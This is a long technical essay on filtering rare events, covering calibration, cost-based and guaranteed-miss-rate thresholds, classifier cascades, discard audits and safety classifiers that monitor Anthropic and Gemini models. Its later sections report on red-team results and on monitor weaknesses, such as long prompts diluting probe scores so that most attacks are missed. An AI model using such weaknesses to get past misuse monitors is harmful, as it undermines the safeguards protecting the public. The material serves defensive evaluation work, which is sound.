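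The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration quality. It groups candidates by score, measures the gap between the average score and the share of genuine events in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. When events are rare, almost all the weight falls on candidates with scores near zero. Suppose that, of the million daily candidates in the running example, a filter scores 1,000 at 0.9 and the rest near zero. Only 95 of the 1,000 (9.5%) are genuine events, so the score of 0.9 is too high by about 80 percentage points. If the other scores are accurate, the expected calibration error is still only 0.0008. A filter that gives every candidate a score of 0.0001, the overall share of genuine events, has an error of zero but is useless because it can't distinguish genuine events from false alarms.

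Calibration therefore has to be measured separately for the high-scoring candidates. Labelling them takes little extra work, because people review them anyway. With 200 labels, an estimate of 9.5% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

### What a Bayesian network adds

GOTO, the Gravitational-Wave Optical Transient Observer, searches the sky for the visible counterparts of gravitational-wave events. Killestein, Lyman and colleagues (2021), in *Transient-optimised real-bogus classification with Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a filter for its prototype that gives each candidate a confidence as well as a score. A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain rather than fixed, and GOTO's filter approximates this by switching off some of its units at random each time it runs. It classifies each candidate ten times and averages the ten outputs to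 get the score.

The confidence is one minus the average entropy of the ten outputs. The entropy of an output p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The researchers suggest that people vetting candidates look first at those with both a high score and a high confidence. Low confidence can also point to kinds of candidate that the training set covers poorly.

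Killestein and colleagues did not test whether the confidence matches how often the filter is right. The formula also largely ignores whether the runs agree, which the random switching was meant to reveal, because it averages the entropies of the individual outputs and so measures how undecided each run is. If five outputs are 0.01 and the other five are 0.99, the runs disagree completely and the average score is 0.5, but the confidence is about 0.92 because each output has low entropy.

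They report that the filter's scores are well calibrated without further adjustment, and propose using them directly as probabilities in later software. But their test set has about two spurious examples for each genuine one, while at least 99% of the survey's raw detections are spurious. If 1% of the raw detections are genuine, and each class looks the same in the test set as in the survey, correcting for the different proportions turns a score of 0.8 into a probability of about 7.5%, and a score of 0.99 into about 67%. The survey used a cutoff of 0.8 in live operation. That cutoff may be sensible, but it can't be justified by assuming that 80% of candidates with that score are genuine.

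The filter recovered 97.2% of 877 confirmed transients, with a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8 the figure can only be the same or lower.

### Setting the threshold by cost

With calibrated probabilities, the threshold can follow from the costs of the two mistakes. Let r be the cost of reviewing one candidate and m the cost of missing a genuine event, in the same units. Passing a candidate on costs r, whatever it turns out to be. Discarding it costs m if it is genuine, which has probability p, so the expected cost is p × m. Passing it on is cheaper when

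p > r / m

If a review costs $10 and a miss costs $10,000, the filter should send every candidate with a live probability above 0.1% to review. In the running example, that probability corresponds to a score of about 0.91 from a filter trained on balanced data. Applying the 0.1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would keep far more candidates than the costs justify. The threshold is correct only if reviewers recognize every genuine event they see. If they recognize only 80%, reviewing a genuine event saves $8,000 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.125%.

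Contests and benchmarks often write unequal costs into their scoring. The 2015 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge was an open contest to reduce false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. It used 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening disturbances of heart rhythm, of which the organizers released 750 and kept 500 for testing. Experts had judged 294 of the 750 public alarms, or 39%, to be genuine. The score was

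(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 FN)

where TP and FN are the genuine alarms kept and discarded, and FP and TN are the false alarms kept and discarded. On the public alarms, a filter that kept everything would score 39%, and one that discarded everything would score 24%.

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed alarm and 0 for a correct decision, an alarm is worth keeping if its probability of being genuine exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. Because the challenge score is a ratio, the exact break-even probability depends on the score S already achieved and equals 1 / (2 + 4S). It is 19% for an entry scoring 81%, about the level of the best entry that used only data from before the alarm.

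Very different filters can get the same score. On the public alarms, a filter could score 81% by keeping 99% of genuine alarms and 29% of false ones, or by keeping 90% of genuine alarms and 4% of false ones. A hospital might reject the second filter because it would silence one in ten genuine, life-threatening alarms. Nobody had derived the score's factor of five for missed alarms from the actual harm of a missed arrhythmia, and a larger factor would have favoured the first filter.

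VTaC, a later public benchmark, has more than 5,000 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. These were also the most common type of alarm in the 2015 data. Experts judged most of the VTaC alarms false as well. But genuine alarms are thousands of times more common in both collections than in the running example, so results from intensive care are weak evidence of how well a filter works when only one event in 10,000 is genuine.

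The cost rule can also lower recall without anyone intending it. If events in the running example become ten times rarer, the same 0.1% threshold corresponds to a balanced-training score of 0.99 instead of 0.91, and the filter discards more of the genuine events. This minimizes the expected cost, but it is unacceptable to an operator who has promised to catch a certain share of events. Tong and colleagues recommend limiting the rate of the more serious error directly when people cannot agree on costs, or when weighing those costs against each other would be morally unacceptable, as in some medical diagnosis.

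### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

The Neyman-Pearson approach sets an upper limit on one error rate and minimizes the other. Here the limit applies to the miss rate, because genuine events are the class to protect. The method uses only the ranking of scores, so the scores do not have to be calibrated. A change in the base rate does not affect the limit.

A filter whose threshold is set to miss exactly 5% of the events in a calibration set can have a true miss rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this way of setting the threshold on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 examples split about evenly between two classes. The true error was at or below 5% in only about half of them. By chance, the events in a calibration set can be slightly easier or harder to detect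 than average, and fitting the threshold to them exactly leaves no margin for this. Dividing the class whose error was being limited into five parts and averaging the error over them worked no better.

Their umbrella algorithm, which works with any classifier that produces a score, calculates the margin exactly. With genuine events as the protected class, it runs as follows:

1. Set aside n genuine events and train the filter on the rest, along with the spurious examples.
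2. Score the n events and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a limit a for the miss rate and a tolerated probability d that the limit will fail.
4. Set the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is the largest number for which the sum below does not exceed d. Keep every candidate that scores at or above it.

Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j events from n. Let t be the score below which exactly a fraction a of all genuine events fall. The true miss rate exceeds a only if the threshold, the kth lowest of the n scores, is above t. This happens only if fewer than k of the n events scored below t. Each event scores below t with probability a, independently of the others, so the sum is the binomial probability that fewer than k do.

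The most cautious choice is k = 1, the lowest score among the held-out events. The sum then has a single term, (1 − a)ⁿ, which is the probability that all n events scored above t. It has to be no larger than d, which gives a minimum number of events:

n ≥ log d / log(1 − a)

A 10% limit on missed events at 95% confidence needs at least 29 events, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, just under the 0.05 allowed, while 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. A 5% limit needs 59 and a 1% limit needs 299. With fewer events, no threshold taken from the calibration scores can give the guarantee. Tong and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer data set with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, where a 5% limit on missed cases would need 59 for the threshold alone and more for training. Their alternative removes the minimum by assuming that the measurements in each class follow a bell curve, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

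More held-out events allow a less cautious threshold. With 100 events and a 10% limit, k is 5, so the filter misses 4% of them. With 1,000, k is about 85, and the filter misses about 8%. The gap between these figures and 10% is a margin against an unlucky sample of events.

The guarantee covers only missed events and does not limit the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. At the minimum n, one difficult event determines the threshold, so the number of false alarms may vary greatly from one calibration set to another. The 95% means that if many operators each collected a calibration set and followed the procedure, about one in twenty could end up with a miss rate above the limit, and they could not tell from their own calibration data.

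### Conformal risk control

A weaker guarantee needs fewer events. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that limits the average error. For missed events, it amounts to choosing the highest threshold for which

(calibration events missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The extra 1 counts the next event as one the filter will miss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that some such allowance is necessary because the observed error fluctuates by chance, so choosing the threshold from that error alone fails.

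If the next genuine event comes from the same source as the n calibration events, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. With the threshold at the lowest calibration score, the filter misses the new event only if it ranks last, which has probability 1/(n + 1). Keeping this probability to 1% or less requires n to be at least 99.

That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The miss rate for any particular threshold is fixed and may be higher. With 99 events and the lowest score as the threshold, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, and the probability that it exceeds 3% is 5%. The table compares the minimum number of events each method requires.

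| Limit on the miss rate | Events for 95% confidence (Neyman-Pearson) | Events for the average (conformal) | Chance that a conformal threshold at this minimum exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 | 39% |
| 5% | 59 | 19 | 38% |
| 1% | 299 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 | 37% |

A guarantee that holds on average is reasonable for a company that calibrates thousands of devices separately and cares about the total number of missed events. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee is more useful for an operator who sets one threshold and uses it for a year, because that operator relies on a single calibration.

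The conformal rule is also more general because it applies to errors that are matters of degree. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of each gut polyp that a network failed to outline in medical images. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average share missed over 1,000 random divisions of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual divisions must have exceeded 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, which limits such errors with a chosen confidence by putting an upper confidence bound on them.

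Both versions also average over images. Luo and Zhou point out that a network can satisfy the limit while missing most of the target in some images and almost none in others. They propose adapting the scores to each image and setting separate thresholds for different groups of images.

The conformal proof also requires that the error never increases as the filter keeps more. The number of missed events meets this condition because lowering the threshold can't lose an event the filter already kept, but the share of false items among those kept can rise or fall. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that the rule can still keep such errors approximately within the limit if the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds tried. With 100 possible thresholds, their bound allows the average error to exceed the limit by up to 5.6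 percentage points for 1,000 calibration examples and up to 1.8 for 10,000.

### A test on fire alarms

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applies the conformal rule to cameras that watch for fire. It uses two publicly available networks, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, both small enough to run on cheap devices. Each network draws boxes around possible flames or smoke and gives each box a confidence score. The test used 4,306 images from the public D-Fire collection, some showing fire, smoke or both, and others showing neither.

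A fire alarm needs one decision per image, so the boxes have to be reduced to a single score. Sandireddy compared three ways. The simplest takes the highest confidence of any box. The second, noisy-OR, combines the three most confident boxes as though each were independent evidence, so several weak boxes can add up to an alarm. The third takes the highest confidence but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image.

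All the combinations ranked the images very well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.990 and 0.996, but the same fixed threshold produced very different miss rates for the two networks. Sandireddy then randomly split the images in half 200 times, each time using the fire and smoke images in one half to set the threshold and measuring both errors on the other half. The table gives the results for the highest-confidence score.

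| Threshold | YOLOv8n: missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Calibrated to miss 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Calibrated to miss 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

With the miss rate limited to 5%, the median calibrated threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so no single fixed value would have suited both. The average miss rate was at or just below the limit in all 18 combinations of network, score and limit. The miss rate varied by about one percentage point between divisions, and some divisions exceeded the limit, which is possible because the guarantee applies only to the average.

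Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% multiplied the false alarms by four or five. Ignoring small boxes made the increase much larger, with false-alarm rates of 19% and 22% at the 1% limit, because some of the hardest images contain only a distant fire or a thin plume. Noisy-OR had the fewest false alarms at both limits. For some of the missed images, the network drew no box even at a confidence of 0.001, so only a threshold of zero would catch them, and that would raise an alarm on every image.

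A camera that takes one image a minute takes 1,440 a day, nearly all without fire, so even the lowest false-alarm rate at the 5% limit, 1.2%, would produce about 17 false alarms a day. The true number may be lower, since many of the D-Fire images without fire show scenes that resemble it, and requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number further.

Sandireddy also found that the two networks performed worst on images that showed smoke without flames. At the 5% limit, they missed 8.2% and 8.6% of these images. Their average miss rate was lower because they caught over 99% of images with both smoke and flames. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system may well receive more smoke-only images. If every genuine event were a smoke-only image, the miss rate would be more than 8%, even with correct calibration.

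### When calibration events differ from future ones

Both guarantees require future genuine events to come from the same source as the calibration events. The fire-alarm test met this condition because each random split drew both halves from the same images. Sandireddy acknowledges that the condition may fail when cameras, scenes or weather change.

The effect on the miss rate is easy to calculate. Suppose an operator has limited the miss rate to 1% with 299 calibration events, and later 20% of genuine events are of a new, fainter kind that the filter recognizes only half the time. The overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. Ten times as many calibration events of the old kind would make the 1% figure more precise and leave the 10.8% unchanged. (A later section describes a case in which test events left out a whole kind of real event.)

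Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the operator knows how much more common each kind of event is in use than in the calibration set, the rule can weight the calibration events accordingly. This takes more data because, if some events count double, the allowance for the next event doubles too, and a 1% limit needs at least 199 events instead of 99. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of event that are missing from the calibration set. For shifts of unknown form, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on the miss rate that adds up the differences between each calibration event's distribution and the new event's. With 99 calibration events that each differ by one percentage point, the bound no longer rules out any miss rate.

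The Tomo-e Gozen test set described earlier has 363 detections from only 125 objects. Detections of one supernova are likely to have similar scores, so the set carries less information than 363 independent events would. Counted by object, it is large enough for a 5% limit but too small for a 1% limit, which requires 299. Sandireddy also noticed near-duplicate images in D-Fire, which could make a classifier look more reliable on a random split than it would on new scenes.

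Wrong labels usually push the threshold in the opposite direction. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, studied what happens when some examples in the protected class do not belong there. Spurious candidates labelled as genuine tend to have low scores, so the algorithm lowers the threshold to keep them. In one of their simulations, 15% of the protected class was mislabelled. A threshold set to miss 5% of the events labelled genuine missed only about 0.6% of those that really were, but it kept about 70% of the spurious candidates. A threshold set with correct labels would keep about 36%.

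Labelling errors do more harm when the limit on lost genuine events is strict. If 1% of the labels in a calibration set of 299 events are wrong, the set has a 95% chance of containing at least one spurious candidate. At that size the lowest score sets the threshold, so one obvious artefact labelled as genuine could make the threshold so low that the filter keeps almost everything.

Yao and colleagues correct for wrong labels by adjusting the threshold, using an expert-supplied lower bound on the share of labels that are wrong. Understating this share is safe because it only leaves some unnecessary false alarms. Using a best estimate is unsafe because, in their simulations, even an unbiased estimate failed to keep the miss rate below the limit with the required probability. Operators may prefer to recheck the lowest-scoring calibration events by hand, but they should remove an event only on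 evidence that the filter didn't use. Deleting events just because they look unconvincing removes the hardest genuine ones, which raises the threshold because the remaining events are easier.

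## Running a cheap classifier before an expensive one

A well-chosen threshold gets the most out of a given filter, but doing better requires a better classifier, and the best ones often take too much time or computation to run on every candidate. A cascade avoids most of that computation by first running a lightweight classifier on every candidate to discard those that look clearly spurious, then running the more demanding classifier only on the rest.

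### Viola and Jones's face detector

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, used a cascade to find faces in images fast enough for live video. Their detector tests a window at every position and size where a face could appear, so nearly all the windows are background. One of their test collections had 507 faces in about 75 million overlapping windows.

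The first stage of Viola and Jones's face detector measured only two features, such as whether the eye region was darker than the cheeks, and took about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set, which meant it also kept 40% of the image windows without faces. Each stage discarded the windows it rejected and passed the rest to a slightly more complex stage. The full detector had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features, but it computed an average of only ten features per window because the early stages rejected most windows.

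In the longer journal version, Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier. Accuracy was about the same, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. They trained each later stage on faces and on the background windows that the earlier stages had wrongly kept. For the full detector, they searched about 350 million background windows and collected up to 6,000 of these hard negatives per stage.

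An early stage should miss almost nothing but can allow many false positives, whereas ordinary training minimizes total errors. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones penalized a missed face more than a false alarm. Their training method adds features one at a time, and when they applied the whole extra penalty at the start, it influenced only the first feature. Spreading the penalty over every round worked better and roughly halved a complete detector's false positives at 91% recall. The comparison is not exact, because each detector's early stages determined the training examples for its later ones.

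### Combined recall, false positives and cost

Suppose stage i has recall dᵢ and false-positive rate fᵢ, both measured on the candidates that reach it. A candidate survives only if every stage keeps it, so the rates multiply:

combined recall = d₁ × d₂ × d₃ × …

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

Ten stages that each have 99% recall and a 30% false-positive rate together have 90% recall and a false-positive rate of about 6 in a million. Each stage can therefore let through many spurious candidates, as long as it keeps almost every genuine one.

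If stage i costs cᵢ per candidate and passes on a share pᵢ of what it receives, then

average cost per candidate = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

When genuine events are rare, pᵢ nearly equals the false-positive rate. The table shows two stages applied to the running example. The first has 98% recall and the second 97%, and the last two rows show alternative outcomes for the second stage.

| Candidates remaining | Genuine | Spurious | Precision |
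|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After a first stage that keeps 1% of spurious candidates | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| After a second stage that keeps 1% of those | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| After a second stage that keeps 10% of those | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per candidate and passes about 1% of candidates to a second stage that uses 100, the cascade averages about 2 units per candidate, fifty times less than running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for half of those 2 units. Because it has to examine every candidate, the cascade can never reduce compute by more than a factor of 100, the ratio between the two stages' compute per candidate.

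*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives costs for a security system with a language model as the expensive stage. In a two-day test, simple detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals. The system then combined related signals and sent 85 alerts a day to the language model, which kept 22 or 26, depending on the model. Detection cost about $0.0001 a day, and the language model cost $0.07 or $0.76. Sending every event to the model at the same price per call would cost about $340 or $3,800 a day.

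### When both stages make the same mistakes

The second stage can make the same mistakes as the first, just as a filter can repeat its detector's mistakes. The 9,999 spurious candidates that the first stage kept are harder to classify than a random sample, and Viola and Jones noted that this gives later stages higher false-positive rates at the same recall. If the second stage keeps 10% of the spurious candidates instead of 1%, precision falls from 49% to about 9%.

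*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language-model tools for authorized break-in tests, describes the overlap with a number ρ. This is how often the second stage simply repeats the first stage's decision on candidates that the first got wrong. In the running example, the second stage's false-positive rate on those candidates becomes

ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1%

A ρ of only 0.09 raises it to 10%. If ρ is 1, the second stage adds nothing. The review warns that two stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. It recommends a second stage that comes from another provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or applies a rule-based check to something the first model cannot fabricate.

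Overlap between the two stages' errors affects recall much less than it affects the false-positive rate. Suppose the stages have 98% and 97% recall when tested separately on all genuine events. Together they keep 95% of those events if they miss entirely different ones, and 97% if the second would also miss every event that the first misses. The combined false-positive rate can be anywhere from zero to 1%.

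### Why the first stage limits recall

In the running example, the second stage cannot recover the two genuine events that the first discarded, just as a filter cannot recover events that its detector missed. When Viola and Jones lowered the last stage's threshold until it kept everything, the detector had the recall of the stages before it, and they could raise recall further only by loosening an earlier stage. Missing data has a similar effect. In another test from *Dynamic Reasoning*, late and lost log entries reduced the recall of one method of combining signals from 62% to 58%, and no language model placed after it could recover the events it missed.

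An operator who sets a limit on missed events, as in the previous section, must therefore divide that limit among the stages. It often makes sense to give the first stage only a small share, because loosening that stage mainly adds computing time. In the running example, raising its false-positive rate from 1% to 5% would raise the average computing time from 2 units to 6, still far below 100. The second stage would also have to reject more spurious candidates, although the additional ones should be easier to reject.

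### One threshold or two

In Viola and Jones's cascade, an early stage can discard a candidate but only the last stage can accept one. A cascade with two thresholds also lets the cheap classifier accept candidates outright:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, discard the candidate.
- If the score is between the thresholds, let the expensive classifier decide.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, keep the candidate.

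This avoids running the second classifier on clear cases at both ends of the score range. But when genuine events are rare, few candidates score above the upper threshold, so accepting them early avoids few runs. It can also add many false alarms. If 100 of the 9,999 spurious candidates in the running example scored above the upper threshold, the second classifier could not reject them. False alarms would double, and precision would fall from 49% to about a third.

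Letting some signals bypass the language model can still work if the bypass is selective enough. The security system in *Dynamic Reasoning* lets 21 rare, severe signals a day skip the model, and only two or three of the 42 to 47 alerts that analysts receive each day are false.

Some designs let the first classifier make the final decision only when it judges a case harmless. *HydroJEV* (2026), which concerns attacks and faults in water networks, justifies this by arguing that dismissing a real attack or fault is the most serious mistake. But the first classifier can still make that mistake by wrongly judging a case harmless. A second version of the system accepts a harmless verdict only when another classifier agrees, and sends all other cases to a language model. This is safer, provided the two classifiers do not make the same mistakes.

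Sending more cases to the next stage can reduce accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that check whether language models have made unsupported statements. Each classifier forwarded the cases it was least confident about. For three types of task, accuracy peaked when the first classifier forwarded 20–30% of cases. For another, forwarding any cases reduced accuracy. The first classifier was the most accurate, so beyond some point, forwarding more cases replaced its decisions with worse ones.

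### Activation probes

For a deployed language model, a probe can serve as an extremely cheap first stage. As the model processes text, each of its layers computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

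log odds = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this sum. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

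### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues started from a single "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned language model that judges each answer together with its prompt. It used 50% more compute than the previous generation, which had separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

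The paper's intermediate system ran two language models in sequence. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 times the compute of the second stage, with 77% of it used by the first stage, which matches the share in the paper. With that ratio between the stages, the two-stage design cannot reduce compute by more than a factor of three. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from the updated second-stage model and more efficient software.

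The final system replaces the first language model with a linear probe. Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the answer token by token as Claude writes it. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the score of the opening towards 0.5. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the log odds over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token would not trigger a flag. They also weighted the training penalty at each token:

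weight at token t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z is the averaged log odds. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the harmless opening correctly without a penalty. A confident mistake in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two:

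final log odds = 0.55 × probe log odds + 0.45 × classifier log odds

Viola and Jones's detector discards a window's score once the window passes a stage, but this system also uses the probe's score in the final decision. On about 7,000 exchanges from adversarial testing, the combination of probe and classifier performed better than either alone, and better than a combination of two language-model classifiers that used more compute. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two language models.

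However, those 7,000 exchanges were all attempts to obtain harmful information. The lower correlation suggests that the probe and the classifier miss different attempts, but it does not show whether they wrongly flag the same harmless requests, which is what precision mainly depends on. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so the second stage has to reject many of them.

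From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without blocking them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the four systems, with compute use relative to the previous generation.

| System | Computing cost | Flag rate on live traffic |
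|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of the single exchange classifier and about 1/8 of the compute of the intermediate cascade. If the probe uses almost no compute, escalating only 5.5% of traffic reduces compute about 18-fold compared with running the same second stage on everything. The rest of the 40-fold reduction comes from using a second-stage classifier that needs less compute.

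Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the earlier system in 2025. That comparison overstates the improvement due to the new design, because the earlier system flagged only 0.073% of traffic when the team rebuilt it for the new paper. Different thresholds or traffic could explain much of the drop from 0.38%. The final system flags slightly more traffic than either of the two intermediate designs.

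In about 1,736 hours of adversarial testing, people made roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate they would have found about four in the final system, so finding one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

### What a flag rate does not reveal

The flag rate depends on three other quantities:

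flag rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Cunningham and colleagues report none of the three for live traffic. A flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 of every million exchanges, is compatible with very different levels of performance. The table gives four hypothetical cases.

| Genuine misuse per million exchanges | Misuse flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
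| 10 | 9 | 491 | 90% | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 499 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 450 | 50 | 9% | 90% |

If misuse is rare, the flag rate limits the false-positive rate to not much above 0.05%, so the system would wrongly interrupt at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000. But the flag rate does not limit the miss rate. A system that flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate and would miss almost all misuse. A fall in the flag rate can mean fewer false alarms, more missed events or less misuse.

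### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports miss rates and false-positive rates separately on test sets, but gives no results from live traffic. Its probes examine prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for requests to help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary programming and defensive security work. The research informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, but the team tested its cascade offline.

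The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. To choose the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then assign prompts to the probe from the top or bottom of its ranking, choosing whichever end adds less error per language model call avoided. The error can fall at first because the probe correctly classifies some clear cases that the language model gets wrong.

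The researchers compared classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates on several test sets. A false alarm on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on harmless security questions counted less than a missed attack. By this measure, the probe they selected for the cascade had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either one alone. The improvement over Flash is tentative because the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, but the cascade avoids running Flash on about 92% of prompts.

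Kramár and colleagues put the cascade's cost at roughly 1/50 of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about 1/12 as much as sending all of them, so the two figures don't fit well unless the deferred prompts are unusually short. According to an appendix, the setting with the lowest error defers about 3% of prompts, which would cost about 1/33 as much as sending all of them. More than a third of the test prompts were attacks, so the deferral rate and the cost could be quite different on live traffic.

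Long inputs were the main difficulty. Some test prompts had around a million tokens, mostly code, but the researchers had trained these probes only on short prompts. The table compares three probes with Flash.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
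| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens barely changes the average over a million-token prompt. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a long prompt still dilutes the signal. The selected probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the length of the rest of the prompt matters much less.

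Taking the maximum score raises the risk of false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, with 1.2% false positives, but training cost 22 times as much.

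Even the selected probe would produce mostly false alarms on its own, with a precision of about 1% at the running example's base rate. It also missed 42% of the attacks from automated adversarial testing, compared with 21% for Flash. Lowering the first threshold would send more of those attacks to Flash, at a higher cost, but any that still scored below the threshold would never reach Flash.

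## Estimating how many genuine events were discarded

People review the candidates a filter keeps, so its precision is easy to measure. Its recall also depends on the genuine events it discarded, which are mixed in with a huge number of spurious candidates that nobody reviews. Operators can look for these events with a discard audit, in which people label a sample of the discarded candidates. When misses are rare, a random sample has to be very large, so operators need more efficient ways to sample or checks that don't use the discards.

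### How large a random sample has to be

In the running example, the better filter keeps 95 of the day's 100 genuine events along with about 100 spurious candidates, and it discards the other 999,805. Five of the discarded candidates are genuine, or about one in 200,000.

Suppose an auditor labels 3,000 random discards and finds no genuine event. If a share p of all discards is genuine, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The sample therefore rules out only shares above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. That share of the 999,805 discards is nearly 1,000 missed events, so with 95 events kept, recall could be as low as about 9%. Even if the filter had missed 100 events instead of five, reducing its recall to 49%, the sample would still contain no genuine event 74% of the time.

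To certify 90% recall, the auditor has to rule out 11 or more misses. If there are 11 misses, a sample containing a fraction f of the discards includes none of them with a probability of about (1 − f)¹¹, which is 5% when f is 23.8%. The auditor therefore needs to check about 238,000 discards and find no misses. Even a good filter with only five misses would fail this test about three-quarters of the time. An audit that allows a few misses in the sample needs an even larger sample.

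Spreading the audit over a longer period reduces the number of labels needed each day. Certifying 90% recall for a month of about 30 million discards takes a clean sample of about 282,000, or 9,400 labels a day. The total is nearly the same as for a single day because the estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of labels, not on the share of discards they cover. However, the result is an average for the month and could hide a week of low recall.

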